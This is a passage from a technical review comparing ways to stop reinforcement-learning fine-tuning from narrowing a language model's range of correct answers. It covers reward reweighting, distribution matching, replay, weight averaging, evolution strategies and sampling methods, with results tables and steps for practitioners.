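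r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

Outputs below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. In the example, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward becomes 1 + β log 3. At β = 0.5, that is about 1.55. The optimum then gives each answer a weight of π_ref(y) exp(reward/β):

| Answer | Reference probability | MARA reward | Weight | Final probability | With ordinary rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
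| A (correct) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 × e² = 2.22 | 44% | 62% |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | 1.55 | 0.10 × 3e² = 2.22 | 44% | 21% |
| C (wrong) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 12% | 17% |

The final odds of A over B are 1 to 1 at any positive β. The wrong answer also becomes less likely, because B's extra reward increases the total weight of correct answers.

In a simple test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with equal rewards for both. With ordinary rewards, all but one run ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the model initially preferred. With MARA, many runs learned to give both numbers about equally often.

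The gains were less clear when Qwen3-1.7B was trained on creative requests using a reward model. The better of two MARA versions scored 1.60 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, and gave an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with GRPO's 4.0. But both counts have a standard error of about 0.25, and diversity measured by embeddings was no higher than with GRPO and lower than in the base model.

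MARA treats all outputs above the threshold as equally good, so a low threshold gives up some quality. It also depends on a KL penalty, which many RLVR recipes don't have. Without the penalty, β is zero and so is the correction. MARA also equalises the probabilities of complete outputs rather than methods, so if one method has 35 equally good wordings and another has seven, the first still gets five-sixths of the probability.

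#### Differential smoothing

Gai and colleagues also pay more for rare correct outputs, but let the developer choose how much. Their theoretical version adds −γ log π_ref(y) to the reward of each correct output. At the optimum, the probabilities of correct outputs are then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 − γ/β).

When γ = β, A and B become equally likely, as with MARA. When γ is half of β, the odds are 1.7 to 1 in favor of A. When γ is larger than β, B becomes more likely than A.

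The practical version, DS-GRPO, changes GRPO's advantages and uses the current model's probabilities at sampling, π_old:

- For a correct answer, the advantage becomes A − γ₊ log π_old(y).
- For a wrong answer, it becomes A + γ₋ log π_old(y).

Log-probabilities are negative, so the first change raises the advantage of every correct answer, and raises it most for the rarest. The second lowers the advantage of every wrong answer, again most for the rarest. The second change therefore lets wrong answers become less varied, which an entropy bonus would counteract.

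Their Theorem 3.4 compares differential smoothing with an entropy bonus, but it needs careful reading. It measures diversity by

σ = Σ(π(y)/C)² − 1,

where the sum runs over correct outputs and C is their total probability. A lower σ means more diversity. For example, σ is −0.375 when A and B have shares of 75% and 25%, and −0.5 when their shares are equal. The theorem as printed gives differential smoothing a σ at least as high as the entropy bonus, which would mean equal or less diversity, although the text describes the result as superior diversity.

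The proof supports the more modest result that differential smoothing can match the entropy bonus's diversity with at least as much accuracy, without moving further from the base model. Under settings that make γ/β the same for both methods, the shares of correct outputs, and therefore σ, are identical. Differential smoothing has the advantage because it doesn't use part of its distance from the base model to make the distribution over incorrect outputs more even.

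The method often improved both accuracy and coverage. Across several models and five maths benchmarks, pass@1 was 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than with GRPO, and pass@64 was 0.5 to 6.7 points higher. Gai and colleagues separately compared the method with the base model, drawing up to 8,192 samples per problem.

| Samples per problem | GRPO's change from base | DS-GRPO's change from base |
|---|---|---|
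| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

DS-GRPO was slightly behind between 16 and 128 samples, but it did not eventually fall below the base model, as GRPO did. It also did better than an earlier "unlikeliness reward", which ranks correct answers by probability and penalises the more likely ones.

Differential smoothing makes verifier errors more harmful, because a rare wrong answer that the verifier accepts earns a larger bonus than a common correct one. Developers should therefore check some of the least likely answers that pass.

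#### Inverse probability scaling

Policy-gradient steps favour A because the model produces it more often. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, cancel this effect by dividing each reward by the outcome's probability. In the three-answer model, the slope for each answer's logit becomes

r(y) − π(y) × (sum of the rewards of all outcomes).

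The slopes are 0.4 for A, 0.8 for B and −1.2 for C, whereas ordinary training gives A a slope three times as large as B's. The distribution stops changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so A and B end at 50% each.

The GRPO version estimates each probability from the group of samples:

scaled reward = r(y) / max(frequency of the outcome in the group, ε).

The floor ε prevents extreme values. If a group of eight contains three copies of A, one of B and four of C, each copy of A gets a reward of 2.67 and B gets 8. The total reward is 8 for both A and B, however often each appeared.

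Sinha and colleagues ran their main test on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which every problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. They trained Gemma-3 4B and measured the share of those answers that appeared in its samples. A second baseline was FlowRL, a method designed to produce a whole distribution of answers.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring causes | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
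| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Finding logical rules | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains in coverage from any of the reweighting methods, but they depend on the group size. On the first task, coverage was only 17.6% with groups of four, about the same as GRPO's in the main comparison. Larger groups did better, but not consistently. Depending on the floor, coverage ranged from 25.6% to 35.3% with groups of 32 and from 36.5% to 42.2% with groups of 64.

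The method also needs a rule for when two outputs count as the same outcome. All correct solutions to an ordinary maths problem have the same final answer, so treating the final answer as the outcome scales them all equally and doesn't preserve different ways of solving the problem. If every distinct text counts as its own outcome, each outcome usually appears once, and the scaling again has no effect. In a small navigation test with two equally good destinations, the trained policy kept visiting both but used only a few of the routes to each.

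When rewards are graded, training a model to produce outcomes in proportion to their reward can favor mediocre outcomes if there are many of them. If two excellent outcomes each score 1 and 100 mediocre ones each score 0.1, a model that fully meets this objective produces a mediocre outcome 83% of the time. A developer can avoid this by setting a quality threshold first.

Sinha and colleagues say that maximizing expected reward inevitably causes diversity to collapse, even with a KL penalty or entropy bonus. But their derivation includes neither term, and adding a KL penalty changes the optimum. Even without a KL penalty, the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers diverge more and more slowly, because the answers' advantages shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

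MARA and inverse probability scaling both improved on REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules, on a task called SYNTH, but REINVENT's own score differed widely between the two papers. GX-Chen and colleagues report that REINVENT found 1,614 molecules above the stricter quality threshold and MARA found 1,796. Sinha and colleagues report 418 for REINVENT and 1,580 for inverse probability scaling. The second paper's gain is far larger, but its final result is below the first paper's baseline. The set-ups may differ, so these results can't be used to rank the methods.

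Mesh Learning, the remedy for collapsing accuracy, similarly adjusts rewards among correct answers, but it balances methods of solution instead of individual outputs.

### Scoring sets of samples and whole distributions

#### Training for pass@k

If someone will use the best of k samples, a developer can train for that directly by rewarding a set of k samples when at least one is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, this scales the gradient by the same factor that the gating method for overtraining uses:

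k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × the ordinary gradient of p.

With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 when p is 10%, 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.004 when p is 90%. The objective therefore moves effort from easy problems to hard ones.

The multiplier in the formula is the same for every correct answer to a problem, so A still gains on B under pass@k training, as it does in ordinary training. Pass@k training stops reinforcing A sooner, which limits the narrowing, but the model gets no extra reward for keeping B alongside A.

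Gai and colleagues tested one version with k = 4. On maths, it raised pass@64 slightly but lowered pass@1. On Countdown, training collapsed. They suggest that the method is unstable because it can give a correct solution no reward, which makes the updates noisier.

#### Matching a target distribution

Other methods specify how probability should be spread and train the model towards that target. The usual target makes the probability of each output proportional to exp(r(y)/α), where a larger α gives a more even spread. FlowRL learns the constant log Z that makes these probabilities sum to 1, and in outline it minimises

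(log Z + log π(y) − r(y)/α)².

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, avoid learning Z by setting a target only for the answers in each sampled group. Their method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), compares two sets of shares:

p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ exp(r_j/α)

q_i = exp(φ_i) / Σ exp(φ_j)

Here φ_i is the answer's average log-probability per token. DMPO adds λ times the average of (p_i − q_i)² to GRPO's loss. Two correct answers with the same reward have the same target, so this term favours whichever is currently less likely per token.

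They tested it mainly on hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. These problems have many valid solutions of differing quality. The quality ratio below compares each solution with one from a standard solver and counts invalid solutions as zero. All the results are for 7-billion-parameter models that received the problems as images.

| Method | Valid solutions | Quality ratio |
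|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7% | 38.4% |
| Pass@k training, first version | 56.0% | 33.3% |
| Pass@k training, second version | 62.7% | 34.8% |
| FlowRL | 58.6% | 38.9% |
| DMPO | 61.9% | 43.1% |

DMPO found the best solutions but not the largest number of valid ones, although the paper's text claims it did both. Pass@k training found at least as many valid solutions as GRPO, but they were worse on average. On six maths benchmarks, average accuracy was 44.5% with DMPO, 42.5% with GRPO and 40.2% with FlowRL. FlowRL's weak results here and on HypoSpace both come from papers that propose a rival method, so they may understate how well it performs when carefully tuned.

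DMPO's main results show better solutions, but they don't directly show more varied ones, because they include neither pass@k nor a count of different solutions. DMPO also needs GRPO's ordinary loss, since the matching term alone gave a quality ratio of 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO's.

The theory behind DMPO is also doubtful. Li, Li and colleagues blame collapse on the direction of the KL divergence that policy-gradient methods implicitly minimise, an explanation that GX-Chen and colleagues dispute. Li, Li and colleagues also state that perfect matching would make the model sample answers in proportion to exp(r/α), but averaging over tokens prevents this. With α = 1, an answer with a reward of 1 should be e times as likely as one with a reward of 0. Perfect matching instead produces a gap of 1 in log-probability per token, so if both answers have 100 tokens, the first becomes e¹⁰⁰ times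 as likely.

### Rewarding difference directly

All the methods so far work from probabilities or correctness. A developer can instead measure how much each output differs from the others and include that in the reward. One simple score is the share of other answers in the group that express a different idea:

d_i = (number of other answers that differ from answer i) / (n − 1).

DARLING, from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a trained classifier to decide whether two answers have the same meaning. It multiplies a diversity score based on these judgements by the quality reward. The paper reports higher pass@1 and pass@k on competition maths than training on quality alone, and better and more novel answers on creative tasks.

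#### How training can game a diversity score

Every diversity score measures variety imperfectly, so training can raise the score without producing more useful variety. If the score counts distinct word sequences, the model can raise it by swapping in synonyms. If it uses embeddings, adding irrelevant details or changing the language may raise it. If it relies on a classifier, the classifier may count a trivial change as a new idea.

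Suppose a group of eight answers contains five good ones that share an idea, one good one with its own idea, and two unrelated pieces of nonsense. The repeated answers each have a diversity score of 3/7, or 0.43, and the other three each score 1. If the reward is quality plus twice the diversity score, a repeated answer gets 1.86 and a nonsense answer gets 2. If the reward is quality times diversity, a repeated answer gets 0.43, the good original one gets 1, and a nonsense answer gets 0.

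This is why developers usually apply diversity scores only to good outputs. EVOL-RL's separate score ranges serve a similar purpose.

Multiplying quality by diversity can still favor a mediocre answer over an excellent one when quality is scored on a scale. An unusual answer with a quality of 0.5 earns 0.5, more than an excellent answer that shares its idea with four others. Setting a minimum quality helps, as does evaluating the finished model with a different diversity measure from the one used in training.

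#### Choosing varied preference pairs

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the training pairs instead of the reward. For each prompt, the method samples a pool of answers and scores them for quality. It then pairs the most unusual high-quality answer, as the preferred one, with the most typical low-quality answer, as the rejected one. Training then proceeds as in DPO.

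The paper reports 45.6% more diversity in generated descriptions of people and 74.6% more in stories, with quality similar to standard training. A weakness of the selection rule is that it is unlikely to pick a bad but unusual answer as the rejected one, so training rarely lowers that answer's probability directly.

#### Exploring different final answers

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* makes a deliberate exception to the rule of rewarding variety only among good outputs. If a model has never solved a problem, it has no good outputs for that problem and can find one only by trying different final answers. This exploration is more urgent because the paper finds that the loss of diversity spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones.

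The method uses software to count final answers, which is possible because a maths problem usually attracts a limited number of different ones. One version encourages the model to search during training by giving each answer a bonus that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times that answer has appeared so far in training. A second version penalises answers that repeat within the current batch and aims to keep the finished model's samples varied.

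Both versions improved accuracy and reduced the loss of diversity on competition maths. But counting final answers cannot preserve different routes to the same answer, because a model that always solves a problem with algebra gets the same bonus as one that alternates between algebra and geometry.

### Comparing the methods

The experiments used different models, tasks and baselines, so the figures below do not show which methods work better. Changes are relative to GRPO except where noted, and model sizes are those used in the experiments described here.

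| Method | Extra cost | Needs a diversity measure? | Pass@1 or quality | Pass@k or coverage | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Very small | No | Depends on the task | Pass@8 from −9.0% to +3.4% | 8B |
| Forward KL or JS with rehearsal | Eight samples per problem before training | No | Higher | Higher, but often below the starting model | 32B |
| MARA | Reference-model probabilities | No | Higher on creative requests | Mixed | 3B |
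| Differential smoothing | Very small | No | +0.2 to +2.9 points | Pass@64 +0.5 to +6.7 points | 8B |
| Inverse probability scaling | Counting outcomes | Yes, a rule for identical outcomes | Not reported on HypoSpace | 2.7 to 6.4 times the coverage | 4B |
| Pass@k training | Small | No | Lower on maths | Slightly higher on maths, collapse on Countdown | 8B |
| DMPO | One extra loss term | No | +2.0 points on maths | Not reported in the main results | 7B |
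| Explicit reward for difference | A classifier or embedding model on every group | Yes | Higher for DARLING than with quality alone | Higher for DARLING than with quality alone | 8B for EVOL-RL |

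## Changing the data, the schedule and the sampling

A team can also keep its quality-only reward and change the training data, the length of training, the final weights or how it samples from the finished model. Some of these changes need no further training, so a team can test them on a model that has already lost diversity.

### Choosing the fine-tuning data

SFT data determines the range of answers from which later training starts. In Olmo 3, data from two teacher models led to a steeper loss of diversity than data from many sources, although the datasets also differed in other ways.

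Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, varied the number of solutions per problem in the fine-tuning data. They used the number game Countdown, because a program can list every valid solution, and measured coverage, the share of those solutions that appear in a model's samples. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 47% coverage when fine-tuned on one solution per problem and 77% when fine-tuned on eight. A GRPO-trained version of the same model reached only 27%, though it was more accurate on single attempts than their main supervised fine-tuned model (43% versus 33%). The main difficulty with adding solutions is finding them. For most tasks no program can list them, so a developer has to sample several models or pay people to write them.

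One of their results seems to contradict the advice against relying on a single teacher. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's solutions varied more in its first calculation than the Qwen base model did. Different metrics may explain this. Zhou and Li compared the reasoning, and a long solution can begin in many ways. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before comparing what was left.

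### Reusing earlier answers

According to the theory of repeated curation, mixing enough original data into every round limits how far a model can drift. Answers from earlier rounds are a cheaper supplement because the developer has already paid for them.

*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) selects varied answers for training in iterative DPO. In each round, the newest model writes up to 50 answers per problem, which join a pool of answers from all earlier rounds. A filter removes answers whose embeddings lie far from the rest, because selecting for variety alone tended to pick poor answers. The method then starts from a random answer and repeatedly adds the one that makes the selected set most varied. Each problem contributes at most five preference pairs, so that easy problems don't dominate the training data.

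The table compares DIVE with the standard loop, using Mistral-7B, 50 answers per problem and the best of six rounds. Diversity here means the embedding distance among correct answers.

| | Diversity | Pass@1 | Pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, standard loop | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K, DIVE | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH, standard loop | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH, DIVE | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

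DIVE made correct answers more varied, but the model did not solve more problems in 50 attempts (pass@50). With ten answers per problem instead of 50, DIVE raised pass@50 on MATH from 58.0% to 61.0%, so its effect on pass@k is inconsistent. Selecting for variety contributed more than enlarging the pool.

In the standard loop, drawing 50 answers instead of 10 made the model less diverse, although a larger sample should catch more rare solutions. With larger samples, more problems also get a full set of pairs, so the extra training may have outweighed that benefit.

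#### Replay during reinforcement learning

*DyJR* (2026) applies a similar idea to GRPO. After each training step, it stores some of the correct answers, along with the probabilities the model gave them at the time, and deletes them eight steps later. Until then, a Jensen–Shannon penalty discourages the model from moving away from those probabilities. The method stores up to 20% of all answers during the first 20 steps, when entropy falls fastest, and up to 5% after that.

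Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 29.8% accuracy on six maths benchmarks after training with GRPO and 34.1% after training with DyJR. Another model grouped 16 solutions to each of 50 problems by strategy. The base model used an average of 2.6 strategies per problem, the GRPO model 1.3 and the DyJR model 2.2. These counts include strategies that led to wrong answers, so they do not measure the diversity of correct solutions. On the Spider database questions, pass@16 was 80.3% with GRPO and 87.3% with DyJR, both below the 93.2% that an earlier study reported for the same starting model.

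Replaying old answers adds a modest amount of compute and storage. Each step replays one old answer for every eight new ones, and the store of old answers does not grow with the training set.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, keep old answers for the whole run. Their verifier identifies which solution an answer represents, such as a particular colouring of a graph. The method stores one example of each solution it finds and regularly fine-tunes the model on all the stored examples with equal weight. A solution that the model found once therefore gets as much practice as one it found a thousand times. On five tasks with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, their main version raised pass@8 by 90% relative to a GRPO variant and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. Replaying solutions in proportion to how often the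 model had found them preserved less variety.

The two methods differ in how long they keep an answer. In *DyJR*, extending the limit from eight steps to 64 lowered average accuracy from 34.1% to 30.9%. One possible reason is that DyJR ties the model to old probabilities, which go out of date as it improves, while the other method only teaches the model that a solution is correct. The tasks also differ, because a verifier can tell two graph colourings apart, but for ordinary maths problems someone would have to decide which solutions count as different. Neither method can replay a solution that the model has never found.

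### Stopping early and working on unsolved problems

Saved checkpoints show how much stopping training early would have helped. Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with PPO and drew 320 samples for each of 150 test problems.

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 75 | 12.9% | 48.2% | 54.3% | 28.3% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 44.1% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
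| 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The last 125 steps of training were wasted, since the model is better at step 150 than at step 275 on every measure. Choosing between steps 50 and 150 is harder, because stopping at step 50, where pass@256 peaks, would give up most of the gain in pass@1. Early stopping requires only the evaluations, but it can't achieve the best pass@1 and the best pass@256 together.

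Directing updates to unsolved problems, as the gating method for RLVR does, lets a run continue with less overtraining. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* suggests a test for when this is needed. It compared how many training problems were solved at least once during a reinforcement learning run with how many the base model solved in the same number of samples, and found that reinforcement learning eventually had solved fewer. At that point, a developer could draw some attempts at unsolved problems from the base model or an early checkpoint, though the paper did not test this.

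### Averaging early and late weights

Weight averaging combines an early checkpoint's variety with a late one's accuracy. Dang and colleagues average each parameter of the two models:

w = ½ w_early + ½ w_late.

The early checkpoint comes from the end of the first pass through the SFT data. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than either original, and making it requires no training.

To explain why this helps, they prove an upper limit on average pass@k for k of at least 2:

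average pass@k ≤ 1 − (b² + v)^(k/2),

where b is the average error rate and v is the variance of the success rate across problems. Suppose two models are both right half the time on average. If the first has a success rate of 50% on every problem, its pass@4 is 94%. If the second succeeds 90% of the time on half the problems and 10% on the rest, its pass@4 is only 67%. Longer SFT lowered b but raised v. Raising the temperature had the opposite effect, while averaging the weights lowered both.

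On GSM8K, the averaged model's pass@1 and pass@k kept rising as the late checkpoint trained for longer. On MATH-500, averaging improved results by 5% to 7% when choosing among many samples. GRPO also reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the averaged weights than from the early or final SFT checkpoint.

Zhou and Li tried a narrower version on their PPO run, blending step-50 weights into layers 20 to 28 of the step-275 model. The table compares this with other changes to the same model, based on 64 samples for each of 100 problems.

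| Change to the step-275 model | Pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Asking for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Blending in step-50 weights | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Drawing half the samples from step 50 | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Blending raised coverage by more than a third without lowering accuracy. Drawing samples from both checkpoints raised coverage much more, but many of the step-50 model's answers were wrong. A team with a reliable verifier can discard those answers, and the main drawback is then having to run two models.

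*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found a smaller benefit in code. It blended a model trained for pass@1 with one trained for pass@8 in several proportions and divided the samples among the blends. At 1,000 samples, the blends together solved 3.5% more problems than a single checkpoint. Of 203 hard problems, 71 were solvable with some proportions but not others.

Averaging can also protect skills outside the training task. *OPDArena* (2026) moved trained models partway back towards their base models. This could keep much of the gain on the training task while recovering accuracy on other tasks. The best proportion varies, so a team should test several.

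### Replacing the gradient update

Evolution strategies keep the reward and change how training uses it. Each step has three parts:

1. Make N copies of the model and add a different random change, εᵢ, to each copy's weights.
2. Score every copy on a batch of problems and standardise the scores to get zᵢ.
3. Move the original weights by α × (1/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ, where α sets the step size, so that they shift towards the changes that scored well.

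Two papers from August 2026 found that evolution strategies (ES) preserve pass@k better than ordinary reinforcement learning. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared ES with GRPO using the same amount of computation. The table gives averages over six tasks for the first three models, which were trained on GSM8K, and over four maths benchmarks for the last, which was trained on harder problems.

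| Model | Pass@1: base | GRPO | ES | Pass@32: base | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

ES had the highest pass@32 every time, but GRPO had the highest pass@1. ES also slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1. Some of the coverage that ES preserved could therefore be due to weaker training.

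Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, offer evidence against that explanation. They counted the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained or lost the ability to solve after training. On OlympiadBench, ES gained 56 and lost 15, while a published reinforcement learning checkpoint gained 33 and lost 49. ES therefore taught the model to solve more new problems, in addition to preserving more of its existing ability. The advantage in pass@k held for models of up to 32 billion parameters, but the larger models were again compared with checkpoints trained by other groups, so the update rule was not the only difference.

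It is unclear why ES narrows the model less. When the random changes are very small, the average ES update points in the same direction as the gradient of expected reward, which favours common answers, so the benefit must come from something else, such as the size of the random changes. Both papers relied mainly on pass@k and did not count how many different correct methods the models used.

ES saves memory because it needs no backpropagation, but a team has to replace its training software and run many altered copies of the model at each step. Ba and colleagues also found that ES moved the weights about 40 times as far as GRPO. Performance on other tasks mostly held up, though not on every task.

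Training with ES for the first half of the budget and GRPO for the second half gave the last model in the table a pass@1 of 52.3% and a pass@32 of 79.2%. With Llama, the same sequence gave a pass@32 of 76.5%, lower than with either method alone.

### Sampling the finished model differently

#### Temperature

Raising the temperature lowers accuracy because it affects every token in an answer, even where only one is correct. In the Countdown test, raising the temperature recovered less than half as much coverage as blending weights did. Dang and colleagues likewise found that an ordinary SFT checkpoint could not match the final averaged model's pass@k at any temperature.

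Sampling rules that remove the least likely tokens hardly helped. A small model's pass@4 on GSM8K stayed at about 67% with each of three such rules, even at their best settings. It would have been 83% if the four attempts had always been the model's four most likely different final answers. Much of the loss therefore comes from sampling the same answer more than once.

Drawing more samples may not help either. At step 275 of the Countdown run, the model failed to solve 33 problems that it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 samples per problem. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 samples per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on programming tasks with several hundred valid results on average. It produced between one and four. Mixing answers from two different models yielded more solutions than using either alone. The GPT-5.6 Sol result does not show which stage of training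 narrowed the model's answers.

#### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, from Zhang and colleagues, prompts the model for several responses in one output, each with an estimated probability. Earlier responses are in the model's context, so it can avoid repeating them, which it cannot do when responses are sampled independently. The prompt in *Gacha Decoding* (2026), for example, requests a chosen number of responses "from the full distribution", each with a probability between 0 and 1.

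The benefit of verbalized sampling seems to come mostly from asking for a list of answers, and the probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers to questions that have many. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities to the request raised coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o.

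A model's stated probabilities may also not match its behaviour. In one case from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model gave the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target distribution. If the proportions matter, software should make the random choice from the model's list.

Lists suit short answers better than long proofs. For longer work, *Gacha Decoding* describes sampling a brief plan at a temperature of 1.2 and then writing the full response at the normal temperature. This confines the extra randomness to the plan but requires a second call to the model.

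#### Naming a method

Asking the Countdown model for "a different method" barely changed its coverage, but giving it a specific first step worked much better. Zhou and Li started its response with a number and an operation that they knew could lead to a solution, such as "Let me try: 4 *". The share of attempts that found a valid solution beginning that way rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Choosing the remaining steps at random would have succeeded only about 7% of the time.

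They also tested 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 samples at step 275. When they supplied the opening, the step-275 model completed 53% of its attempts correctly, compared with 48% for the step-50 model. The later model could still carry out these solutions but had lost the tendency to begin them. This helps explain why general prompts and higher temperatures recover little, while supplying the right opening recovers a lot.

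A solver can supply the openings for Countdown, but a developer can also take them from the base model's samples. When Zhou and Li gave RLVR-trained models first calculations that only the base model had used, the trained models reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH-500. Mesh Learning similarly uses method prompts to suggest specific approaches, but during training.

### Steps for a team whose pass@1 is rising while pass@k falls

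1. Pause the run and measure every saved checkpoint on the same held-out problems, at the number of samples the application will use. If an earlier checkpoint is better there, use it.
2. Average the latest weights with those from near the peak of pass@k, trying several proportions.
3. If a verifier will check every answer, try dividing the samples between the early and late checkpoints. Test specific openings from the base model before relying on a higher temperature.
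4. If more training is necessary, resume from the best averaged model, skip problems it already solves reliably, and replay recent correct answers.
5. If pass@k was already falling during SFT, rebuild that dataset with several solutions per problem from more than one source.
6. If narrowing returns, compare a reward that favours rare correct answers with evolution strategies in a small run before changing the main one.
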